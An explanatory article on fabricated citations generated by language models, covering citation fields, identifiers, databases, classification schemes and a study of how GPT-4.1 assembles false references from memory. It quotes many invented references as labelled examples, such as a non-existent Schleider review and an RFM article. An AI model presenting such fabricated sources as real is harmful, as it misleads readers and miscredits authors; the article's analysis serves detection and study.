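# Fabricated citations built from real fragments: how they form, where they appear and how to stop them

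## What a reference contains and where it can be checked

A fabricated reference is a bibliographic entry whose details, taken together, match no existing work. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often produce these entries when people ask them for sources. Readers have found fabricated references in court filings, medical papers and conference proceedings. Many contain real details, such as the name of a working scientist or the title of an existing journal. A fabricated reference is recombined if at least one of its details comes from a real work.

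*The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a *Nature* feature, annotates a reference that an AI model generated during a 2025 study. The reference credits Jessica Schleider, Madelaine Abel and John Weisz with a 2022 review that does not exist, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions". It places the review in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, on pages 351 to 378, and includes a DOI, the string that publishers assign to an article so that readers can find it online.

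Each detail looks right on its own. The three psychologists are real and have published together in that order. *Do Immediate Gains Predict Long-Term Symptom Change?* (Schleider, Abel and Weisz, 2019) reports on a trial of a single-session intervention with 96 participants aged 12 to 15. The journal did publish volume 18 in 2022. The title follows a pattern common in review articles, and a real review in the same volume is titled "Psychopathy: Current Knowledge and Future Directions". The DOI starts with the same characters as the journal's real DOIs, but it does not link to anything.

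The page range shows that the reference is false. Annual Review of Clinical Psychology's *Volume 18, 2022* (2022) lists a review of recurrent depression that ends on page 357 and a review of suicide among African American adolescents that begins on page 359, so pages 351 to 378 would cover the end of one article and most of the next. A reader who did a quick search might still decide that the reference merely had the wrong year, because Schleider's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a genuine 2025 review, in volume 21 of the same journal, whose title begins with the same five words. But Schleider's seven co-authors on that review include neither Abel nor Weisz.

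### The fields of a scholarly reference

Each part of a reference is a field. Daemen University's *Reference List*, a library guide, sorts the fields under four questions: who is responsible for the work, when it appeared, what its title is and where a reader can get it. The "where" fields take up the most room, and for a journal article they are the journal's name, the volume, the issue, the page range and a DOI or link. Volume and page numbers come from print, where readers use them to find the right volume on the shelf and the right page in it. The author list and title are usually enough to identify a work, since few works share both, and the year helps to separate several works by the same people on the same subject.

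Because the fields overlap, a reader can often find a work even when some of them are wrong. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, examined 141 references to identifiable works that OpenAI's GPT-4o model had written. Where the model gave a DOI, it was wrong 38% of the time. The volume number was wrong in 30% of cases, the title in 16% and the author list in 15%. These are metadata errors, which are wrong details in a reference whose intended source can still be identified. Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as real only if its title and authors closely matched a publication, which by itself lowers the error rates for those two fields.

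Some faulty references fall between a metadata error and a fabrication. Naddaf and Quill describe one that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, found in a dental paper. Its title resembled that of a 2021 preprint of his, but it named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper traced the reference to a language model's suggestion, and the paper's journal corrected it.

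A single wrong field can be serious when it is the author list. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, includes a reference with a real title, the correct venue and the correct DOI. The listed authors are all prominent in the field, but none of them wrote the paper. A reader who only clicked the DOI would find a real article with the expected title, so a proper check compares all the fields against a single record.

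### The parts of a case citation

American case citations give similar information in a shorter form. Under the *Indigo Book* rule reproduced in Wiki Law School's *Manual of Legal Citation/Cases*, a citation should include the case name, the volume and first page in a reporter (a published series of court decisions), a pincite (the exact page the writer relies on), the court and the year. The *Indigo Book* is a free citation manual. The official reporter for the Supreme Court is the *United States Reports*, while the *Federal Reporter* covers the federal courts of appeals in successive series (F., F.2d, F.3d and F.4th), as Peking University School of Transnational Law's *Citing Cases* explains.

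*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives this example of a false citation: "*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The numbers and abbreviations mean that the decision starts on page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*'s second series, that the writer relies on pages 352 and 353, and that the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit decided the case in 1993. The volume and page exist, but the case there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The citation has a borrowed identifier, which is a working location that leads to a different work.

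Many court decisions never appear in a printed reporter. Lawyers often cite these by docket number and Westlaw number, which consists of the year, the letters WL and a serial number. Westlaw is a subscription research service, so a reader without a subscription may have no direct way to look up that number.

### Identifiers

Scholarly identifiers do a similar job to a reporter's volume and page. A DOI (digital object identifier) has a prefix that stands for the registering organisation and a suffix that the organisation chooses. A central service redirects the DOI to the work's page. A PubMed ID is a plain serial number that the US National Library of Medicine gives to each record in PubMed, its biomedical index. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or without journal publication, numbers each paper by the year and month of submission and the order of arrival. The arXiv number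 can appear inside a DOI.

A working identifier proves only that it belongs to some work, which may not be the one cited. PubMed IDs and arXiv numbers run in sequence, so a made-up number within the right range will usually open a real record. DOIs are less regular, but they offer little more protection. Of the fabricated references that Linardon and colleagues found, 33 had a DOI; 21 of those DOIs opened real articles on unrelated subjects, and 12 did not work at all. A broken DOI doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated either, because GPT-4o often attached wrong DOIs to genuine works.

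### What the databases hold

No single database covers all scholarship or all case law, and the gaps differ.

| Database | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Crossref | Records that publishers deposit when they register DOIs | Works without a DOI, and DOIs from other agencies, including arXiv's |
| PubMed | References and abstracts in medicine and the life sciences | Most work in law, the humanities and computer science |
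| OpenAlex | Works from Crossref, repositories and other sources, free to search | Reliable details for many of its newer records |
| Semantic Scholar | Papers from many disciplines, with citation links, free to search | Many books and much humanities scholarship |
| Google Scholar | Articles, books, theses, preprints and US court opinions | An official interface for checking programs, and a guarantee that every entry is a real work |
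| CourtListener | US court opinions, free to read | Some decisions, many official page numbers, and notice of whether a case is still good law |
| Westlaw | US decisions with reporter page numbers, including many unreported ones | Free public access |

Crossref (2026) counted 182.5 million records on 24 April 2026, of which 123.1 million were journal DOIs. OpenAlex (2026) put its index at 477 million works. According to OpenAlex's *xpac* documentation, more than 190 million of these were added together in November 2025, their data quality is generally lower, and searches by program leave them out by default. A checking program on default settings can therefore miss a work that OpenAlex holds.

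Google Scholar, by contrast, can list publications that don't exist. Tay (2025) discusses one entry that had 43 citations there but matched no publication (*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*). Google Scholar builds some entries from other papers' reference lists, so a false reference can get its own entry when authors copy it from one another.

A source missing from a database may still exist. Liu and colleagues tested language models as citation checkers on excerpts from legal briefs, which included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as false. OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and it confirmed 40 of the others through wider searches. Pincites, which point to a specific page, were impossible to confirm in 19.9% of the opinions that the models retrieved, because those opinions had no usable text or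 no page breaks.

Checks of the scholarly literature produce the same kind of false alarm. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature*'s news team manually checked the 100 publications that an automated tool had ranked as most suspicious. The team found at least one apparently non-existent source in 65 of them. The references in 22 were genuine, and the team could not decide about the other 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

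Establishing that a work does not exist takes a longer search. Linardon and colleagues started with Google Scholar, then searched for the full author list, then for the full title. If nothing turned up, they repeated the process in Google, Scopus (a subscription index), PubMed and WorldCat (a library catalogue). Finally, they went through the relevant journal issue and used the publisher's search. Checking the issue is the most convincing step where it is possible, because an issue has a fixed list of contents. The invented Schleider review fails this check. An unpublished report or an old conference paper may have no such list, in which case a checker can only record that the search found nothing.

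Free access to court judgments also varies by country. Liu and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that expected people to verify cases with "a simple search on CanLII", the free national database of judgments. US courts cannot expect the same, because no free service there is as complete.

### Writing from memory and writing from a search

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) explains that, as a result, words that tend to occur together end up close to each other in the model's internal space, with "dog" near "puppy" and far from "dinosaur". When a user types a request, the model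 computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model produces a reference in the same way, and no step in this process looks up a record. After Schleider's name, the names of her co-authors are likely continuations, and the number 18 is a likely continuation after the name of the journal and the year 2022.

Many chatbots can run a search first instead of generating a reference from memory. This method, known as retrieval grounding, places the search results in the text that the model continues. The model can then copy the correct title and DOI from the results, but it still writes token by token and can copy a detail wrongly or cite an unsuitable result.

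Researchers turn off a chatbot's search when they want to test its memory alone. On 10 March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi did this with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, asking for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). An error rate from such a test does not show how the same chatbot performs with search on, so any published figure needs to be reported with the model's name and whether search was on.

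### The word "hallucination", and errors older than AI

Most writers call this kind of false output a hallucination. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used the word in 2015, before ChatGPT existed, for a false citation link that a small text-generating network had produced. Robin Emsley, editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, objected to the term after asking ChatGPT for studies linking antipsychotic treatment to changes in the thalamus, a region of the brain. ChatGPT gave five references. One was a real study on a different question, and Emsley could not find three of the other four in PubMed or Google Scholar.

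Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, argued against calling made-up sources "hallucinations", because a hallucination is a false perception and a chatbot that makes up a source has perceived nothing. Emsley preferred two terms from the US government's definition of research misconduct: "fabrication" for making up data or results, and "falsification" for altering or omitting them. Both words suggest intent, so Emsley offered "confabulation" for cases where one assumes no malice. The editorial *Confabulated references in the age of AI* adopts that word.

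Resnik and Hosseini use "hallucinated" only for a machine's output and accuse only people of fabrication. They think an author who publishes non-existent references may commit research misconduct when those references serve as data, as they do in a literature review.

A term's scope matters more than the choice of term. Cohen and Yagel (2026), in *Did you cite your sources?*, use "hallucinated" for references that are fabricated, inaccurate or incomplete. Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT models produce false case citations, and counted only citations that matched no real case or joined a case name to another case's location. Studies with such different definitions could report very different rates for the same references. "Fabricated" has the practical advantage of describing the entry itself, whatever produced it.

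Mohammad Hosseini told Naddaf and Quill that misspelled names and wrong years, journal titles and DOIs were already common in references before generative AI. Liu and colleagues' checking program found more than ten human typing errors in the citations of appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. Invented citations were rare, but Liu and colleagues point to a December 2009 filing in a federal case in Puerto Rico that discussed one, thirteen years before ChatGPT.

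## Kinds of fabricated reference

The title and author list do most to identify a work, so the main kinds of fabricated reference differ in which of the two is real. In a wholly invented source, neither matches an existing work. Some other fabricated references credit an existing work to people who did not write it, and others credit real people with a title that nobody has published.

### The three main kinds

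In 2025, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted a paper that cites "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments" by John Smith and Jane Doe. The reference gives volume 32 of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, page numbers, a DOI and a link. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues found no work with these authors or this title and no such article in the journal. The DOI and link were also fake. The researchers work at GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations. The journal is real, but its name alone doesn't identify an article, so the source is still wholly invented.

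A fabricated reference can combine one paper's title with another paper's authors. Morley, in *The fake citation landscape*, examines a reference to "Functional human beige adipocytes from induced pluripotent stem cells", which *Diabetes* published in 2017. The volume, issue and first page are correct. The real authors are Anne-Claire Guénantin, Nolwenn Briand, Émilie Capel and others, but the reference lists Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur, whose names appear together on a 2007 paper in *Cell* about gene expression in the brain. Morley, whose employer sells citation checks, adds that researchers now receive alerts about citations to papers they never wrote, while the true authors lose the credit. Sometimes the false names come from no single paper. Shmatko and colleagues found a real preprint, "Expectation maximization pseudo labels", listed under the names of nine people who did not write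 it.

Another NeurIPS paper cites a non-existent work by a real author. It credits the economist Claudia Goldin with "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap", in volume 104 of the *American Economic Review*, pages 348 to 353. Goldin never published anything with that title, and those pages contain an unrelated article. Morley describes a similar reference, which credits Tobias Holder with "Momentum-space topology in materials" in *Nature Communications*. Holder has published in that journal on related topics, so even an expert would have little reason to doubt the reference without looking it up.

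### Borrowed identifiers, near-miss titles and placeholders

Any of the main kinds of fabricated reference can also include a real identifier that belongs to another paper. One NeurIPS paper cites Alex Wang, Rishi Bommasani, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Song and Zhilin Zhang for "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks", with the number arXiv:2107.13586. The number leads to a real paper, and its first four digits, which stand for July 2021, match the year in the reference. But that paper has a different title and different authors.

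A fabricated citation can use another case's Westlaw number, just as it can use another case's reporter page. Liu and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania attorney who cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, which a federal court in New York decided one day after the date in the citation.

A near-miss title differs from a real one by a word or two. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a collection of references for testing citation checkers, gives the example "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need". If the other fields lead to the real paper, a near-miss title is a metadata error. If they lead to a different work or to none, a reader can't tell which work the writer meant, and the reference is fabricated. Many cases lie between the two. A reference to "Llamba: Efficient LLMs with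 Mamba-based distillation" has an arXiv number that opens a paper with a similar title, but only one author appears in both the reference and the paper. The year is also wrong, since the reference gives 2024 and the arXiv number dates from February 2025.

Unfilled placeholders are the easiest fault to see. Two references in the NeurIPS papers name the author as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another names "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang". Three more have arXiv numbers that end in "XXXX". A placeholder does not prove that the source is invented. For each "Firstname Lastname" reference, Shmatko and colleagues suggested a real paper that may have been the intended source.

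One reference can combine several of these faults. A NeurIPS paper about a simulator for AI agents cites "WebVoyager", a real paper, with the wrong authors (John Doe and Jane Smith) and a borrowed identifier (the arXiv number of a different article).

### Metadata errors and unsupported claims

A metadata error leaves the source easy to find. Morley describes a reference to Kramer and Boelk's study of family conflict at the end of life that gives the right authors and title but the wrong journal. A title search finds the article in the *Journal of Pain and Symptom Management*.

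Shmatko and colleagues instead classify faulty references by whether a person would plausibly have made the mistake. They count the typo "Deep leaning" as a flawed reference to "Deep learning" by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but they count the same title under the name "Samuel LeCun Jackson", in a journal called *Science & Nature*, as a hallucination. This test is practical for a company that looks for signs of AI use, but the count depends on a guess about the cause of each error, because nobody can tell from a wrong journal name alone whether a person or a model put it there.

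An accurate reference can also fail to support the sentence that cites it. In a federal defamation case, an attorney cited the Pennsylvania decision *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about identifying the exact defamatory words. The decision exists at the location given, but Liu and colleagues found nothing in it on that point. A checker has to read the source to catch this, because the reference matches its database record. This is a serious fault in an argument, but the reference is not fabricated.

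### Four published classifications

Researchers have classified these faults for different purposes. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) uses five categories to explain how fabricated references got past NeurIPS reviewers. Kim and colleagues defined 14 types to test which errors a checking program misses. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), another test collection, groups errors by which field is wrong. Liu and colleagues derived five types for legal citations from court filings.

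In HALLMARK, `chimeric_title` means a reference with real authors and an invented title, and `hybrid_fabrication` means one with a working DOI and false details. `plausible_fabrication` means a reference in which everything is invented but realistic. Ansari's "semantic hallucination" is a title that suits the field but belongs to no real work. The table shows the closest match for each kind.

| Kind | Ansari | Kim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
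|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented source | Total fabrication | `plausible_fabrication` | Compound errors | Non-existent citation |
| Real title, wrong authors | Partial attribute corruption | `swapped_authors`, `merged_citation` | Author-level: fully fabricated authorship | None |
| Real author, non-existent work | Partial attribute corruption, semantic hallucination | `chimeric_title` | Title-level: invented title on the same topic | None |
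| Borrowed identifier | Identifier hijacking | `hybrid_fabrication` | Metadata-level: identifier of a different work | Case name mismatch |
| Near-miss title | Partial attribute corruption | `near_miss_title` | Title-level: substituted keyword or paraphrase | None |
| Unfilled placeholder | Placeholder hallucination | `placeholder_authors` | None | None |
| Metadata error | Partial attribute corruption | `fabricated_doi`, `nonexistent_venue`, `future_date`, `wrong_venue`, `preprint_as_published`, `partial_author_list`, `arxiv_version_mismatch` | Author-level: added, missing or altered names. Metadata-level: wrong venue or year, invalid identifier | Incorrect pincite |
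| Real source, unsupported claim | None | None | None | Content misrepresentation, verbatim misquote |

The legal column has gaps because a case citation has no author field. Ansari's "partial attribute corruption" appears in four rows because it covers real titles with false authors, real authors with false titles, and correct venues with the wrong year. A title search finds the real work when the authors are false but fails when the title is false, so the category is too broad to show which check would have worked.

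Three of the four classifications come with collections of test references. These collections do not clearly separate fabrications from metadata errors, because their makers usually change part of a real reference. To make a `fabricated_doi`, Kim and colleagues replace the DOI of a real paper with one that does not work. The title and authors can stay correct, so a reader could still find the paper. Liu and colleagues create a "non-existent citation" by giving a real case an impossible volume, reporter or page. Real filings contain cases that nobody can find under any name, such as "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which one litigant cited in a Nevada federal court.

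### Ansari's count of 100 references

Ansari's study is the most detailed attempt to count the kinds of fabricated reference in published papers. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its staff checked the references the software had flagged and published 100, from 53 papers, that they judged to be hallucinated. Ansari then read each reference with GPTZero's notes and gave it a primary code for the fault a reviewer would notice first and a secondary code for another fault.

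| Category | Primary code | Secondary code |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | 63 |

Ansari calls it a critical finding that all 100 references had more than one fault, but the coding procedure gave every reference a primary and a secondary code, which made this result almost inevitable. The categories also overlap. Of the 66 total fabrications, 50 have "semantic hallucination" as the secondary code, which adds little beyond the fact that the invented titles sounded plausible. Kim and colleagues sorted 72 fabricated references from three earlier investigations, including GPTZero's, and 57 of them fitted a single type. But they also found that real fabricated references usually have several wrong fields, so Ansari's underlying observation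 is probably right, even though the 100% figure is weak evidence for it.

Some of the 66 references classed as total fabrications contain real elements. Ansari defines the category as having no overlap with any real work, with authors, title, venue and identifiers all invented, but the examples include the *IEEE Transactions* reference to Smith and Doe and two others that name real conferences. Only two of GPTZero's notes on the 100 references mention a journal that does not exist. About a dozen references with no exact match have titles that resemble a real paper's.

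One total fabrication had a real source behind it. The reference credits "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation" to Mehdi Azabou and others. After GPTZero published its list, the researchers whose NeurIPS paper contained the reference said they had meant "Mine your own view", a 2021 preprint by Azabou and different co-authors. No reader could have worked that out from the reference, so it is fair to call it fabricated. But the first author was real, so Ansari was wrong to describe the authors as invented.

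Individual names can also make a fabricated reference hard to classify. GPTZero notes whether a reference's author list matches that of a real paper, and a list can fail this test even if everyone on it exists. One reference credits "Neural surgery for memorisation" to Wenwen Chang, Tal Schuster and Yann LeCun. GPTZero found no matching authors or title, which would suggest a total fabrication. But LeCun is a well-known AI researcher, so the reference could also be classified as a real author with a non-existent work.

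The figures for identifier hijacking do not fit Ansari's own definition, which requires a valid arXiv number, DOI or link that leads to a different paper. The primary and secondary codes together put 33 references in this category, but only 22 of the 100 references contain a complete arXiv number, DOI or link. GPTZero's notes describe 13 arXiv numbers that lead to the wrong paper. Another half-dozen or so references have a journal volume and page or article number that belong to a different article, but including them still leaves the total well below 33.

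One example shows how broad "partial attribute corruption" is. A reference credits Mario Paolone and eight colleagues with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", in *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems*, 2020. The nine published a paper together that year, but a reader could find it only from the names and the year, because the reference gives the wrong title, publisher, volume, issue and page numbers. Ansari describes it as a case of real authors credited with a paper they never wrote, so it also counts as a real author with a non-existent work.

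The other example is a reference to "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning" that lists Zayne Sprague, Xi Ye, Kyle Richardson and Greg Durrett as authors. The title is correct, but Richardson was not an author and two real authors are missing. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2024, not at EMNLP in 2023, as the reference states. Because a title search finds the paper at once and three of its five authors are listed, this is closer to a metadata error than to an invented source.

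Judging by GPTZero's notes, these mixed cases seem to split roughly evenly between two kinds. About a dozen of the 100 references have the title of an existing work with false or doubtful authors, and about as many have real authors with a title that does not exist. Ansari combines both kinds in a single figure of 27.

Ansari was the only person to code the references, so we can't tell how often another reader would have disagreed, and he acknowledges that the boundary between total and partial fabrication can be unclear. Thirteen of the references come from one paper, and as many as 12 of those may be among the 66 classed as total fabrications. GPTZero chose the 100 references and left out errors that looked human. It also had a commercial reason to publicise the result, because it was using the analysis to promote its new citation checker, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations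 slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

The broad result still has some support. Kim and colleagues classed 40 of their 72 references (56%) as `plausible_fabrication`. This is lower than Ansari's 66%, and the two samples may share some references, but wholly invented sources made up more than half of each. It would be unwise to conclude more than that from either percentage, or to apply them to medicine or law.

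### How the definition changes the count

One reference on GPTZero's list credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with "DeepFM: a factorization-machine based neural network for CTR prediction", at ICLR in 2015. The title comes from one real paper, and the authors, conference and year come from another. GPTZero counts this as a hallucination because it combines details from two sources. Shi and colleagues would too, since they reject any reference with incorrect authorship.

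ICML, another large AI conference, would not count the DeepFM reference as a hallucination. Its 2026 instructions to area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, list an author list swapped with another publication's as a common error in BibTeX, the file format in which many scientists store references. A real but incorrect venue does not count as a hallucination either. Under these rules the DeepFM reference only needs correcting, and GPTZero's count falls from 100 to 99. A reference that combines the title of "AdaViT" with another paper's author list is excluded for the same reason, which leaves 98.

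The MuSR reference still counts as hallucinated because it lists Kyle Richardson. ICML excuses missing authors and wrong venues, but it treats a reference as hallucinated if it includes someone who did not write the paper. Without Richardson's name, the MuSR reference would pass as a careless citation. This seems backwards, since the MuSR reference names three of the paper's real authors and the DeepFM reference names none. ICML's rules make more sense as a guess about how errors arise, because people often paste the wrong author list into a BibTeX file but rarely add a stranger to the right one.

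How one reference is classified can decide whether a paper gets reported. ICML asks area chairs to report a submission to the conference's organisers if it has two hallucinated references, or one together with other signs of careless AI use. If it has only one and nothing else looks suspicious, the chair just tells the authors.

Other conferences define hallucinated references differently or not at all. Kim and colleagues point out that ICLR's review of its 2026 process grouped non-existent documents with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", although ICML says it follows ICLR's guidance. The ACL conference listed hallucinated references as grounds for rejection without defining them.

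Test results depend on the definition too. One of HALLMARK's public test sets has 519 hallucinated references. In 139 of them, the cited work exists and only the venue, the year or the completeness of the author list is wrong, so removing them leaves 380. Kim and colleagues found that counting flags on these 139 references as false accusations changed which checker came first. They say that the other ten types of hallucinated reference cover works that do not exist, but one of those types, `swapped_authors`, keeps a real title. Under ICML's rules, those references would also have to be removed.

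A strict definition of fabrication counts every wrong author list, because the error takes credit from the people who did the work, whatever caused it. But calling a reference fabricated also accuses a named author, who may have made an ordinary human mistake, and this is a good reason for a narrower definition. Researchers can publish which fields were wrong in each reference, as GPTZero did in its notes, so that readers can apply their own definition and recount.

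## How a language model assembles a reference from memory

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently they bought something, how often they buy and how much they spend. Working from memory, the model cited a 2010 article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra and J. Sikora. (CLV stands for customer lifetime value.) The model listed the article in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1 to 10. No such article exists, but Niimi traced parts of the reference to three real sources.

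### One invented reference, field by field

A reference begins with its authors. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan are real people who published an article on emotions and product preferences with Vijay Mahajan in 2007. "Chitturi" is a plausible surname after a request about marketing, and once it is in the text, "Raghunathan" becomes much more likely. But in the fabricated reference, the initials are wrong and Mahajan's name is missing. Niimi gives no source for Sciandra or Sikora.

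The invented title has the same opening words, up to "Using", as "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis", a 2005 article by Peter Fader, Bruce Hardie and Ka Lok Lee. It then continues with a phrase that would suit almost any business article. The reference now has two authors from one paper and the opening of another paper's title.

Both of those papers appeared in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, so a citation copied from either record would have included that journal. GPT-4.1's citation has a different real journal, whose title fits the phrase "customer data". That journal published volume 9 in 2008 and volume 14 in 2013, so volume 12 is about right for 2010. Pages 1 to 10 are plausible for the first article in an issue.

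The probability of the whole reference is a product:

P(reference | request) = P(authors | request) × P(year | request, authors) × P(title | request, authors, year) × P(journal | request, authors, year, title) × …

Each factor is the probability of one field given the text before it. A high value means the field fits that text, but no factor measures whether all the fields belong to a single work. In ordinary generation, the model also can't go back and change the author list when the title starts to resemble Fader's, so here it ends up citing a work that doesn't exist.

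The same calculation can produce a perfect reference. If a record appeared many times in the training data, the correct token has nearly all the probability at every step, and the model reproduces the record. The account of the RFM reference is reconstructed from the finished text because outsiders can't inspect GPT-4.1's training data. A shared phrase doesn't prove that the model learned it from a particular article.

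### Citation counts and accuracy

To find out when GPT-4.1 copies references and when it invents them, Niimi asked it for five "recent academic papers" on each of twenty computer science topics and looked up all 100 results in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched an existing work but had at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched no known work. The prompt allowed GPT-4.1 to leave uncertain fields blank, but training often rewards models for guessing instead.

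Niimi could not count how often each paper appeared in the training data, so the study uses its Google Scholar citation count as a substitute. A second program, Sentence-BERT, converted each generated reference and its real counterpart into lists of numbers and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning practically identical. For 81 references to existing works, the best straight-line fit was:

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

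| Citations | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 |

Each tenfold rise in citations adds 0.20 to similarity, and citation counts account for a little over half of the variation in similarity (R² = 0.56).

These scores overstate accuracy. GPT-4.1's reference to "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention" scored 0.80 with the wrong co-authors, venue, volume and pages. A reference to a paper with 1,000 citations and a predicted score of 0.74 could therefore have most of its details wrong.

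Niimi also compared average accuracy in the more-cited and less-cited halves of the sample, on a scale from 0 (invented) to 2 (completely correct). The more-cited half averaged 1.245 and the less-cited half 0.725. But this comparison includes the 17 invented papers, which have no real citation count. If Niimi counted them as having zero citations, they all fell in the less-cited half, which would average about 1.09 without them. The straight-line fit is better evidence because it covers only works that exist.

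A second fit uses an S-shaped logistic curve, with similarity rescaled so that the sample runs from 0 to 1:

rescaled similarity = 1 / (1 + e^(2.360 − 0.523 × ln(citations)))

The curve is steepest at its halfway point, where the exponent is zero and ln(citations) = 2.360 / 0.523 = 4.51, or about 90 citations. Niimi interprets this as the point where GPT-4.1 begins to shift from composing references to recalling them. But the curve rises very gradually, from 0.1 at one or two citations to 0.9 at about 6,000. The halfway point does not mean that a paper with 90 citations has an even chance of a correct reference.

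### The claimed saturation point

Niimi puts a second threshold at 1,248 citations, above which papers are "encoded nearly verbatim". That is the citation count of "Revisiting deep learning models for tabular data", the least-cited paper in the group that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly. But the study's examples of errors include four works with more citations than that.

| Work | Citations | Similarity | Predicted by the straight-line fit | Main errors |
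|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Self-supervised learning: Generative or contrastive" | 2,613 | 0.83 | 0.82 | All authors, year, journal |
| "Switch transformers" | 3,143 | 0.86 | 0.84 | Most authors, year, venue |
| "Retrieval-augmented generation for knowledge-intensive NLP tasks" | 12,218 | 0.82 | 0.96 | Last listed author, year, venue |
| "Generative adversarial networks" | 19,612 | 0.91 | 1.00 | Title, year, volume, pages |

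The first two are close to the fitted line, so they look typical for papers with that many citations. The other two are far more famous and fall well below the line. Only 15 references in the sample were completely correct, although about half the sample had more than 818 citations. The figure of 1,248 is best read as the citation count of the least-cited success in a small sample, and it doesn't guarantee that references to more-cited papers will be correct.

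The data do support the weaker claim that results become more consistent as citations rise. The variance around the fitted line was 0.012 in the most-cited third of the sample and 0.039 in the least-cited third. Even a variance of 0.012 means that a typical score was about 0.11 from the line.

### Which fields a model recalls first

Niimi checked seven fields in each of the 68 partly wrong references. Titles and first authors were often right even for papers with modest citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. The accuracy of the year was almost unrelated to citation count (a correlation of 0.04, compared with 0.60 for the title).

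This is likely because a model sees the title of a moderately known paper far more often than its full author list. Blogs, lectures and other articles mention a title or a first author, but they shorten the co-authors to "et al." and rarely give the volume number outside a reference list.

This produces real titles with wrong authors. In the Mega reference, GPT-4.1 gave the correct title and first author, Xuezhe Ma, followed by four people who did not write the paper. In the self-supervised learning reference, every author is wrong. GPT-4.1 had already written the wrong names when it reached the title, but the request still contained the topic, and for a well-known paper that can be enough to produce the right title.

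The early recall of titles is partly a result of Niimi's method, which matched references to real works mainly by title. A reference with a badly wrong title was more likely to count as invented and be left out of the field comparison. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports the gap between titles and authors. It collected 108,000 references from nine openly available models and found that author lists were the least accurate field. One of the stronger models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got 40.2% of titles right but only 13.1% of author lists when asked for 15 references at a time. At least 27% of its references must therefore have combined a correct title with an incorrect author list, though some of those lists may have had only a minor error.

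The finding about years is less secure. Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 guesses a year from the period when a topic was most active. But the weak result for years may come from this one prompt, which asked for recent papers, showed 2023 as its sample year and put the year before the title. In the output, all four works in the table above are dated 2023, although their real dates run from 2020 to 2022. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025), an earlier report on the experiment, even lists the year among the fields that GPT-4.1 tended to get right. Chen and colleagues found years about as accurate as titles (40.6% for the same Qwen model).

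Accuracy also depends on the length of the list. A newer Qwen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, got 55.2% of titles right in lists of five references and 34.4% in lists of fifteen. Across the models Chen and colleagues tested, the first two references in a list were the most accurate, which suggests models give their best-remembered papers first.

### Interference between similar works

Fame can also cause errors when several well-known works resemble one another. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, in the 2014 conference paper "Generative adversarial nets". In 2020 they published "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM*. GPT-4.1 wrongly credited them with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", in the same magazine, dated 2023.

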